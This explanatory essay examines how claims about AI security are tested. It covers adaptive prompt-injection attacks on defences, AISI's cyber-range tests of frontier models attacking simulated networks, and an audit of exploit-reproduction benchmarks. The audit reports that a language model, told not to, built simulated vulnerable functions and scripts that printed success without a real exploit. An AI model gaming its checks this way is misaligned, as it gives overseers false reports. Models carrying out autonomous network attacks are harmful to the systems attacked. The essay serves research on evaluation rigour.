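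Without the code, Carlini could still have pointed out that some of the figures were impossible. To go further, he would have had to rebuild SABRE from the paper's description, and his version would have lacked the step that the developers later called necessary. They could then have blamed his reimplementation for the failure. Something similar happened with the second version, because the developers had not released a trained model for the small images. Carlini trained his own and broke it, and they replied that the defence needed different adjustments for that model. When they released a trained model, he broke that too, the same day.

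Without the code, nobody could have found the faulty line. The dispute would have been between two teams' measurements, and many readers would probably have sided with the paper that had passed peer review. *Auto-ART* describes another case, besides SABRE, where the fault lay in the test. It involved a family of defences that use an image generator to clean up images, and their apparent robustness collapsed once other researchers calculated the gradient correctly.

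### Budgets, costs and proofs

Defence authors sometimes object that an adaptive attacker goes beyond their stated threat model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, restricts its claim to attacks written without reference to the defended model. It treats repeated querying as an additional capability that raises a separate question. The paper also reports an automated adaptive attack, but the search never got enough signal to improve, and the paper declines to count the failed search as evidence of robustness.

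A paper can honestly limit its claim to attackers who never learn anything about the defence. A successful adaptive attack would not refute that claim, and rerunning the original tests comes much closer to being an adequate check of it. But a company can't choose its attackers, and security researchers have assumed since the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that the enemy knows how the system works.

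The objection is stronger when it concerns the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker large computing resources to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Against filters, they also gave it the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by stating the attacker's limits. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies an attacker with full knowledge of how each defence works, no access to the defence's weights and ten rounds of queries.

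Some defences fail even against attackers with few resources. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when it used that knowledge. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a layered defence against an attacker who made no queries and ran no search. The attacker got past it by reading its specification and leaving out a piece of text that the defence looked for. For a company deciding whether to use a defence, such a break is worse than one that takes days of computing.

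A defence that can be broken may still be worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. In the table above, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. The true rise was larger, because the median leaves out the 29% of cases that the attack never broke. But with PIGuard the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. The contest gave mixed evidence on whether defences make attacks harder. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of submitted attacks that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was in place, perhaps because the defended and undefended versions attracted different people or different numbers of attempts.

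The right way to test whether a defence makes attacks take more effort is to measure their success rate at several budgets. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A hundred independent attempts at 4.7% each would succeed 99% of the time, so here too some targets must be much harder than others. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. A company can use figures like these to work out what it gains by blocking an account after ten suspicious attempts. It can't work that out from a rerun of fixed attacks, so anyone who defends a system on the grounds that it makes attacks take more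 effort still needs adaptive tests with a stated budget.

Defences with formal guarantees need a different kind of check. CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and an ordinary program then enforces the plan. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their study because their attack was bound to fail in most test cases. CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. Its developers also showed that information could leak through side channels, which its rules don't cover. Testing such a guarantee means checking the proof, whether the program does what the proof assumes, and whether those assumptions hold in use.

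*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that injected text can't authorise an action in its system, and confirms this with a program that checks every possible case. Adaptive attacks in 30 scenarios also failed to get an action authorised. Thirty failures alone would be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%, so nearly all the assurance comes from the proof and the exhaustive check. The part of the system without a proof stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, but that rate may not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence.

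Proofs also have limits. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes how Ghiasi and colleagues attacked image classifiers that came with certificates of robustness. A certificate covers only a stated class of changes to the image, and an attacker can make others. Progent has a similar gap. The program that checks each action follows fixed rules, so an evaluator can verify it by reasoning, but a language model writes the rules. An appendix to the Progent paper reports the developers' own attacks on that model, and an independent evaluator would need to attack it again with better methods.

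## Repeating claims about what AI systems can do as attackers

One verified success proves a capability claim, but that success depends on more than the model. The model works through agent software, often called a harness, which passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Researchers also choose the tools, the budget, the target and how to judge success. A second team that changes any of these may get a different result from the same model snapshot, and it has to guess any details the first team didn't report.

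Changing only the token budget can turn a failure into a success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits them to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do.

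Budgets also differ greatly between studies. In *NICE* (2026), agents had to set up faulty software and demonstrate a known flaw in it. Each attempt could use at most 90 minutes, 400 calls to the model and $2. The longest attempts reached the limits on time and calls, so some may have failed only because the agent ran out of one or the other. In a network test that AISI published in December 2026, one model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

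An agent's results also depend on its instructions and the environment it is tested in. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents on three known flaws in web software, then ran the best three on 80 flaws. These agents did well on simple flaws in a single library, but consistently failed when several services had to run together. They were also highly sensitive to the guidance in their instructions, so two teams that phrase the task differently may reach different conclusions about the same agent.

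*ReproBench* (2026) gave five models the same harness and instructions, and started every run from a fresh copy of the same operating system. Each model tried 30 known flaws three times, for a total of 450 runs, and the researchers saved the files and a record of each run. Differences between the models' scores are therefore more likely to come from the models, although a harness can suit one model better than another. Three attempts are still too few to estimate a model's success rate on any single flaw precisely, since three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 29%.

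### From available to confirmed

The judge of whether an attack succeeded deserves the closest look, because in these studies it is often a short script that nobody watches. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the public description of a known software flaw, sets up the vulnerable program, writes an exploit and writes the tests that decide whether the exploit worked. The paper reports success on 71 of 102 flaws from the public CVE catalogue, at a cost of about $0.50 per flaw with OpenAI's GPT-4o. People gave the model extra help on 7 of the 71 and confirmed the outcome by hand on another 4, so about 60 successes rested on the automatic checks alone.

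*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examines how much such successes are worth. Chen searched for papers published since 2023 in which language models or agents reproduce, exploit or repair real software flaws, and found 104 that met the criteria. The audit places each artefact on a four-rung ladder.

| Rung | Requirement | What Chen found |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can download the artefact | 59 of 104 papers |
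| Runnable | It completes its intended task, if necessary after repairs to its software environment | 11 of 18 sampled papers |
| Signal-producing | The run gives a candidate sign of the flaw, such as a crash or a success message | 34 of 87 runs of one benchmark |
| Confirmed | The sign matches the flaw's known effect, and disappears both on harmless input and on repaired software | 2 of those 34 |

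Two artefacts were online when Chen first checked but gone when Chen tried to download them, because their authors had used a hosting service for anonymous peer review whose links expire. Chen counted both as unreachable.

Of the 18 papers sampled for the second rung, 10 had artefacts that ran as supplied. One more ran after Chen installed missing software, and seven failed either way. Chen allowed only this kind of repair and did not change the exploits or judges, so a repaired artefact still tested what its authors had built. The installations took between 7 seconds and just over two minutes. The first two rungs together suggest that about a third of the 104 papers have an artefact that an outsider can get to run, though with a sample of 18 the true share could be anything from a fifth to nearly a half.

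The upper rungs concern the benchmark by Lotfi and colleagues. Before running anything, Chen wrote down the effect each of the 102 flaws should have, based on its entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Chen ran 20 cases as a pilot, then the other 82 along with five repeats. The table's 87 runs are this second batch. Of the 34 that produced a signal, 23 matched the expected effect. In one of the other 11, the script printed its success message without checking whether the attack had done anything.

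Chen also found that 58 of the 102 scripts contained a different CVE identifier from the one on their folder. Some of these mismatches may be harmless leftovers from copying. At least two changed what the script tested, but Chen doesn't say how many did in total. One of these scripts, in the folder for CVE-2023-25668, tested a different flaw in the same machine learning library, TensorFlow. Lotfi and colleagues had used CVE-2023-25668 as the worked example in their appendix.

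### The OpenSSL crash and the patched counterfactual

Because a matching signal can still come from something other than the flaw, Chen added two controls. The benign-input control repeats the run with harmless input. If the judge still reports success, it isn't detecting the attack. The patched counterfactual runs the exploit against software after its developers have fixed the flaw, so a real exploit should fail.

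Chen's main example is a 2020 flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A malformed field in a connection request could crash the program. Lotfi and colleagues counted this flaw among their successes, with no human help or manual check. When Chen ran their script, it finished normally and OpenSSL crashed. Since the real flaw also causes a crash, an auditor who stopped there would have called the result reproduced.

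Chen then ran the same script against version 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, and OpenSSL crashed again. The crash was unrelated to the flaw. The script called one of OpenSSL's functions directly with an empty argument, which can crash any version, instead of sending a malformed request. A comment in the script described this as a way to "simulate vulnerability".

Of the 33 signals Chen tried to test this way, three had no repaired version that would build, and 20 of the remaining 30 persisted on the patched software. In some cases, as with OpenSSL, the script itself forced the failure. In others, the judge misclassified normal behaviour as an attack. For one flaw in the programming language Rust, the judge gave a "triggered" verdict on both the faulty and the repaired version because it was reacting to an error that the test program raised on purpose.

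The two controls catch different mistakes. Chen's case-by-case results include 14 signals for which both controls gave a verdict:

| | Absent on patched software | Persisted on patched software |
|---|---|---|
| Absent on harmless input | 4 | 3 |
| Persisted on harmless input | 2 | 5 |

A study that ran only one of the two controls would have accepted two or three signals that fail the other. Four signals passed both controls, but two of them did not match the flaw's expected effect, leaving two confirmed cases. One is a flaw in Beego, a toolkit for building websites. Version 2.3.5 inserted an attacker's text into a page unaltered, while version 2.3.6 made the same text harmless.

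Chen also checked how well the benchmark's built-in judge, which Chen calls an "oracle", predicted whether a signal would disappear on patched software. Among the 30 signals with a verdict, the judge's success message appeared for 6 of the 10 that disappeared and 11 of the 20 that persisted, a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.55, or about 1.1. A reader who thought a signal had an even chance of being genuine should move to only about 52% after seeing the message, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

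### How much the audit settles

The two confirmed cases are a minimum, because Chen could not complete every check. Seven other signals matched the expected effect and failed no control, but Chen lacked at least one result for five of them, and the harmless-input control did not apply to the flaws in the other two. On Chen's evidence, at most 9 of the 34 signals could count as genuine. Cases without any signal are weaker evidence. Many scripts failed because they relied on old operating-system images whose download servers had moved, which is little evidence against what Lotfi and colleagues saw in 2025.

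The figure of 20 persisting signals also has a weakness, because some of the "patched" versions contained no repair. Chen had tried to install fixes through the operating system's update service, which had none for systems past their support date, so signals that persisted on those builds show nothing. Chen says elsewhere that the problem affected a small number of cases. If it affected five of the 20, then 15 of the remaining 25 signals would still have persisted, or 60% instead of 67%.

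Half of the ten signals that disappeared on patched software did not match the expected effect either. Chen's descriptions of the effects may have been too narrow, or the patched versions may have differed from the faulty ones in some other way that stopped the signal. Chen nevertheless counts all ten as genuine when scoring the judges, so the likelihood ratio of 1.1 is approximate.

One of Chen's examples of a judge missing a real success is also weakly supported. It involves Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw in logging software. Chen says the attack worked but the judge missed it because the judge looked for a file that the attack never created. As evidence, Chen notes that the request succeeded and the server replied "Hello, world!", but a server could send that reply without running any of the attacker's code.

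Lotfi and colleagues had run into fake successes before Chen did. They had instructed the model not to build a simulated version of the vulnerable function, but it sometimes did so anyway. They added another checking step, but warned that the model could still "simulate" success and that a person might need to review the code. They also have a fair complaint about Chen's count, because two of the 20 persisting signals come from flaws that Lotfi and colleagues had listed as failures. Leaving those out gives 18 of 28, or 64%, which changes little.

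Chen is less fair about how Lotfi and colleagues checked their results. The benchmark's table has a column for post-conditions, the effects that should follow an attack, and nearly every success has a cross in it. Chen takes this to mean that they never verified those effects. In their paper, however, the column records *manual* checks, which they made only when the automatic tests were insufficient. They did check for the effects, but with automatic tests that Chen's audit shows to be unreliable.

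Of the 71 claimed successes, the audit confirms 2, casts doubt on at least 18, and leaves about 50 largely unresolved. The figure of 71 is therefore not a count of verified exploits, but the audit is too inconclusive to provide a better one.

Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, and Chen describes its results as exploratory. Chen's preregistered main statistical analysis needs results from several benchmarks, but so far Chen has audited only one in this depth. Another team's judges might be much better. Chen has made one attempt on a second benchmark, CVE-Bench, where the official solution to a challenge ran but failed the benchmark's own test. The CVE-Bench artefact supplied official solutions for only 1 of its 40 challenges, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the others can be solved.

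### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Finding a hidden secret is more reliable evidence that an agent's attack worked than a message that its own script prints. AISI uses such secrets, called flags, in its short tasks. For longer attacks it builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to finish it.

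On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete the range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI said the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

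In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model, also called Claude Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI observed that a later version of a model can shift estimates of what AI can do as much as a new model can.

Ten attempts give only a rough rate. The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap widely, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the completion counts on this range alone don't show that the newer version was better. The Cooling Tower results also favor the newer version, since the earlier one never finished that range. One verified completion under AISI's conditions was enough to support the existence claim.

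Those conditions were easy in some respects. The model started with access to the network, and AISI told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

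The press sometimes reported that uncertainty as a finding. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* said AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested it on a hardened network.

AISI's results support only part of what Anthropic claimed. According to the same article, the company had said that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding bugs that others had overlooked. The Last Ones contains a planted route, so completing it shows that the model can find planted weaknesses and combine them into a long attack. That makes Anthropic's claim more plausible, because the skills overlap, but it doesn't test whether the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI listed work on real systems among its plans.

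The result has much of the independence that Chen's benchmark lacked. AISI wrote the tasks, ran the model and decided what counted as completion, although like other government institutes it depended on the developer for access. Other groups' measurements of the same trend provide a second kind of check. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's measurements on programming tasks. Since the two groups use different tasks, a flaw in one set can't explain both figures.

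The levels behind the trend are less certain than its pace. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and nearly two-thirds of its task times are expert estimates rather than measurements. In November 2025, AISI still estimated the doubling time at 8 months.

In July, AISI tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be the strongest of these and found it about level with Claude Opus 4.5 on the cyber ranges. A second team can repeat results on such a model without the developer's permission.

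### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, removed some of the earlier weaknesses. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, with modern login controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and planted no route through it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the agency found no complete route to the target. To succeed, a model had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password, which is very hard to fake.

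AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. The lower bounds of the Wilson intervals are about 76% and 74%. These rates are much firmer than those for Mythos Preview, even though they come from only one or two more attempts, because a uniform result leaves less room for chance than a mixed one.

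A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first. AISI's own review had missed the error. The models still had no passwords, but in AISI's words they began from "a position of assumed compromise". The administrator's password proves that they reached the target, but not that they could have done so from outside. Similarly, the crash in OpenSSL was real but did not show that the exploit worked.

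GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range, and it probably faced the same misconfigured router. If so, the fault alone did not make the range easy, and the gap between the models reflects their ability. Sol might still have succeeded with a larger budget or a better harness. According to Diario TI, AISI considers its results for the Astra models a lower limit for the same reason.

The test had other limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the publicly available models. No security team was watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it clashed with the simulation. The network had no cloud services and no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter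 Haigh warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reported that Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That judgement is about how badly many companies protect themselves, which Zero Energy did not measure.

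OpenAI rates both Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. AISI's result gives that rating some outside support, and it is stronger evidence than anything in the Mythos Preview tests because nobody had planted the route the models found. But it covers only one network and one narrow goal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, so the released version may differ from the one it tested.

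Few others could repeat the experiment, because the range took five months to build and an outsider would need OpenAI's permission to switch off the safeguards. A university department could afford the runs, since twelve at the median cost of $168 come to about $2,000. For the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to start the models from two positions, one inside and one outside. If the models fail from outside and succeed from inside, the difference will show how much the router fault contributed to the first result.

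## What incomplete reporting does to confidence

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in 11 runs out of 11, after a fault cut short a twelfth. Because the twelfth run was reported, readers can see that the full count would have been 11 or 12 out of 12, so the missing result matters little. Suppose the fault had stopped eight more runs and AISI had mentioned none of them. The published count would still be 11 out of 11, but the success rate over all 20 runs could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

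The table sorts omissions into four groups.

| What is missing | Examples | Effect on a repeat | Effect on the published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | Snapshot, quantisation, date | Blocks an exact repeat | The rate may be right, but nobody knows which system it describes |
| How the team tested it | Attempts per request, judge, settings, budget | Forces the second team to guess | Can make unequal comparisons look fair |
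| Results | Number of attempts behind a rate, rows for some models, failed runs | Leaves little to compare the repeat with | Biases the result, usually in favour of the claim |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, variation between runs | Makes it hard to say whether the two results agree | Leaves the figure alone but makes it look firmer |

Omissions that prevent a repeat cause problems when someone tries to check the result. If a paper doesn't name the snapshot, its success rate may be exactly right, but a failed repeat will be only weak evidence against it. In the earlier example, such a failure lowered a reader's confidence from 50% only to 34%, compared with 5% on a known snapshot. Leaving out failures misleads readers immediately. A second team can easily repeat the study, but until one does, readers have an inflated figure and no sign that it is wrong.

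Missing details of the method can mislead readers and make replication fail. Without the number of answers drawn per request, the 89% against 31% reported by Huang and colleagues looks like a fair comparison, and a second team would probably fail to reproduce the 89%.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured how common such problems are in security research that uses large language models. They built on earlier catalogues of machine learning pitfalls, such as the one Arp and others published for computer security in 2022. Fifteen researchers reviewed 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two of them judged each paper separately and then settled their differences. Only 25 of the 648 judgements went to a larger group.

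They looked for nine pitfalls. Three involve training on unvetted web data that an attacker may have poisoned, on text that other models wrote, or on data that includes test items. The other six are trusting a model's labels without checking them, relying on a model that responds to irrelevant features of its input, cutting off inputs that are too long, using one prompt for every model, drawing conclusions about untested models, and failing to identify the model.

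Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was failure to identify the model, which affected 53 of the 72 papers (73.6%) fully and another nine in part. One missing detail was enough. A paper that named a downloadable model and its exact version but not its quantisation, the number of bits used to store each weight, would count. The 73.6% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the papers used untraceable models. The strict rule also makes it less surprising that every paper had a pitfall, since 62 had this one at least in part.

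Failing to identify the model is purely a reporting fault, and an author can fix it by adding a line. Most of the other faults are in the study itself. If a model saw the test items during training, its score is inflated whether or not the authors disclose this, though disclosure lets readers discount the score.

Evertz and colleagues also found that authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their papers, about 41 of 261 cases. Nobody discussed the 62 cases of an unidentified model, as one would expect, since an author who noticed the problem would have added the missing detail. Without those cases, authors discussed about 21%. They were most open about unchecked labels from language models, which they discussed in 9 of 15 cases.

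Some of these counts are more reliable than others. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.69 for unidentified models but only 0.28 for leaked test items and 0.27 for conclusions about untested models. The reviewers found or suspected leakage in 47 papers but rated 27 of those cases only "likely", often because nobody outside the company knows what data a commercial model was trained on.

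Evertz and colleagues ran four case studies to measure how much damage the pitfalls can do. One covered unidentified models. In another, they added a fifth of the test items to the training data of a small model that detects flawed code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of flaws found, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They then tested seven existing models for leakage by asking them to complete 100 messages and 100 functions from a public collection of software flaws, given the first half of each. No model completed any of them correctly. They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here, which goes too far, because a model can learn from an example without being able to recite it.

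In the third case study, about half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting flaws used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens. Unless such a paper reports how many inputs it cut off, readers can't tell whether the model misjudged a flaw or never saw it. In the last case study, a small model's output grew steadily less like the original data over ten generations of training on its own code.

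### What a missing snapshot or quantisation level can hide

The case study on unidentified models gave each model a secret key and instructions not to reveal it. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the answer, so a simple rule can judge the result with little risk of error. Evertz and colleagues made about 1,000 attempts on each model, spread over 16 kinds of attack. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key 4.63% of the time (95% interval about 3% to 6%). The January 2024 snapshot, which had the same public name, revealed it 16.11% of the time (14% to 19%), more than three times as often. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

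The differences for other models were much smaller. Two snapshots of GPT-4 had rates of 9.56% and 8.05%, and three of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 1.81% to 2.31%. With 1,000 attempts each, chance could easily produce these differences, though Evertz and colleagues call them notable. Leaving out the snapshot may therefore not matter, or it may hide a threefold difference, and readers can't tell which without running the tests themselves.

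A second experiment is less convincing. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a detector of hateful posts whose original paper identified its model only as "GPT-4". They tried three versions and got accuracies of 88.7%, 77.2% and 82.5%. The first version detected 82% of the hateful posts, and the second detected 41%. But the third version was GPT-4.1, which came out after the original paper, and Evertz and colleagues list the second elsewhere as GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment shows how much results can change when "GPT-4" is read loosely, but it doesn't show how much snapshots of one model differ.

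Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, matters for models that anyone can download. It lets a model run on a cheaper computer but changes the model slightly. The next table gives the success rates in the secret-key game for copies from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke.

| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
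| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.3% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Readers can't correct a published rate for an unknown level of quantisation, because the effect of quantisation varies between models. Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable, and CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 fit that pattern, but the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama was the least vulnerable in its row. Even knowing the level isn't always enough, because one distributor's 4-bit copy of CodeLlama leaked its secret 15.5% of the time and the other's leaked it 58.2% of the time.

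Evertz and colleagues recommend that authors give the exact identifier of a hosted model, the date, and whether they used the API or the website. For a downloadable model, they recommend giving the source, version and quantisation. Their own appendix follows these recommendations. Where a company keeps its quantisation secret, the entry reads "not disclosed by provider", so readers know that the company withheld the information.

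### Figures without their uncertainty

Usable security, the study of how people deal with security and privacy measures, has a more detailed record of what its papers leave out. Klemmer, Schmüser and colleagues (2025), in *How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?*, listed 52 items that a paper in this field should report where they apply. They checked a sample of 200 papers from 2018 to 2023, which described 253 studies. On average, 30.9% of the applicable items were missing, and no paper reported them all.

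Nearly every study (98.8%) gave its sample size, but only 30.7% justified it. Among studies with statistical tests, 96% gave p-values, but 31.7% left out effect sizes and 51.9% left out confidence intervals. A p-value helps authors claim that an effect exists, but a second team needs to know how large the effect is and how precisely the first team measured it to work out how many people to recruit. If it recruits too few, it may miss a real effect and report a failed replication.

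These papers study people, so their percentages don't carry over to jailbreak papers, but the consequences of incomplete reporting do. If a jailbreak paper reports an 80% success rate without the number of attempts, that could mean 4 successes in 5 attempts or 400 in 500. The 95% confidence interval is 38% to 96% in the first case and 76% to 83% in the second.

### Tables with missing rows

Sometimes a paper claims to have tested ten models but reports results for six. Suppose the six have an average success rate of 90%. Nobody can know the average for all ten, but it has limits. If $k$ of $N$ models have a reported mean of $m$ percent, and the rates for the others could be anything from 0% to 100%, then

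$$\frac{km}{N} \;\le\; \text{mean for all } N \text{ models} \;\le\; \frac{km + 100(N-k)}{N}$$

If only six of ten models are reported and their mean is 90%, the average for all ten lies between 54% and 94%. The width of that range equals the share of models left out, here 40 percentage points. More attempts on the six reported models wouldn't narrow it.

Young's repeat of the TEMPEST attack covered ten models and had an overall success rate of 83.9%. If Young had published results for only the six models on which the attack did best, their average would have been 98.5%, and a reader who took that figure at face value would have been off by nearly 15 points. The formula would have given a range of 59% to 99%, which contains the overall rate.

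Other information can narrow the range. If the table lists the models from most to least vulnerable and stops at the sixth of ten, the missing rates can't be higher than the last visible one. If the six visible rates average 90% and the sixth is 82%, the missing four are at most 82% each, so the average for all ten is at most 86.8%.

Omissions that depend on the results do more harm than random ones. If a computer crash had destroyed four of Young's ten results at random, the other six would still be a fair sample, and their average would be as likely to be too high as too low. The crash would have had only a 1 in 210 chance of destroying exactly the four lowest rates. An author who drops disappointing results always removes the lowest rates, and readers can't correct the average without knowing how the author chose which results to report.

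Authors can make these choices without meaning to deceive. A researcher may assume that a model refused every request because of a faulty connection, or rerun only the experiments that came out low. Fang and colleagues had a sensible reason to repair only the attacks that scored well below their published rates, and they reported doing so.

When results seem to be missing from a paper, a reader should check whether the publication itself is incomplete before blaming the authors. Converting a PDF to text can lose rows, and so can printing a wide table or saving a web page that loads its results in parts. A quick test is to compare the number of rows in the results table with the number of models or attacks that the abstract mentions. If they differ, the missing results may be in the publisher's version, the appendix or a later version.

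Even when a table is cut off by accident, the missing rows may not be a random sample. Fang and colleagues listed their 30 rebuilt attacks by the date of the original paper. On average, the rebuilt attacks did 2.6 points better than the published ones in the first 15 rows and 2.1 points worse in the last 15. A reader whose copy stopped halfway down would conclude that the rebuilt attacks were stronger than the published ones.

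### What a complete table allows

Fang and colleagues gave the published and reproduced success rates for every attack, so anyone can recalculate their averages. The mean difference between the two rates is +0.26 points, as they stated. But the table also has a column of differences, which averages +0.41 because three of its entries in the text version of the paper don't match the rates beside them.

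| Attack | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Difference printed | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −6.3 | −9.5 |

Text conversion can change digits as well as lose rows, so we would need the typeset page to tell whether the three odd entries are misprints. The rates are probably right, since their mean matches the stated one. The mean absolute difference of 5.7 points quoted earlier comes from the column with the odd entries. Calculated from the rates, it is 5.9 points.

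That correction is trivial, but a complete table also lets readers calculate things that the authors didn't emphasise. The median difference is exactly zero. If the 30 attacks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −2.8 to +3.3 points. So although the observed average is +0.26, the rebuilt attacks could still be about 3 points too strong or too weak on average. The interval should be somewhat wider, because eight of the attacks are pairs of variants from the same papers.

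The table also casts doubt on a figure in the text. Fang and colleagues reported that their repairs left six attacks an average of 7.6 points below their published rates, but the six attacks marked as repaired in the table average only 5.7 points below. The difference may have a harmless explanation, such as a later rerun. If the table is right, the repairs raised the average for all 30 attacks by about 2.1 points instead of 1.7.

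Six of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced differ from their published rates by more than 10 points. If they had left those six out as "failed reproductions", the mean absolute difference would have fallen from 5.9 to 3.6 points, and the reproductions would have looked more accurate than they were. Dropping six attacks at random would, on average, have left the difference unchanged.

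Similar arithmetic raises a question about the quantisation results in *Chasing Shadows*, whose caption gives a total of 1,000 attempts for each combination of model, distributor and quantisation level. All seven rates for CodeLlama from TheBloke, to two decimal places, correspond to a whole number of successes in 98 attempts (66, 69, 57, 61, 60, 62 and 19). Possible rates are about 1 percentage point apart with 98 attempts, compared with about 0.1 points with 1,000, so a single rate would fit 98 by luck only about once in a hundred times. Four of the seven rates for Llama 2 from TheBloke also fit 98. The other three fit 994, as do all the rates for CodeLlama and Llama 2 from Ollama.

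Some of the results therefore seem to be based on a tenth of the stated attempts. Evertz and colleagues offer a scaled-down version of this experiment for checking it with fewer resources, and some of its output may have ended up in the table. The large differences still hold, since 66 successes out of 98 are far more than 19. But unquantised Llama 2 had a success rate of 6.1% from one distributor and 11.2% from the other. Chance would almost never produce that gap with 1,000 attempts each, but if the higher rate comes from only 98 attempts, the p-value is about 0.05.

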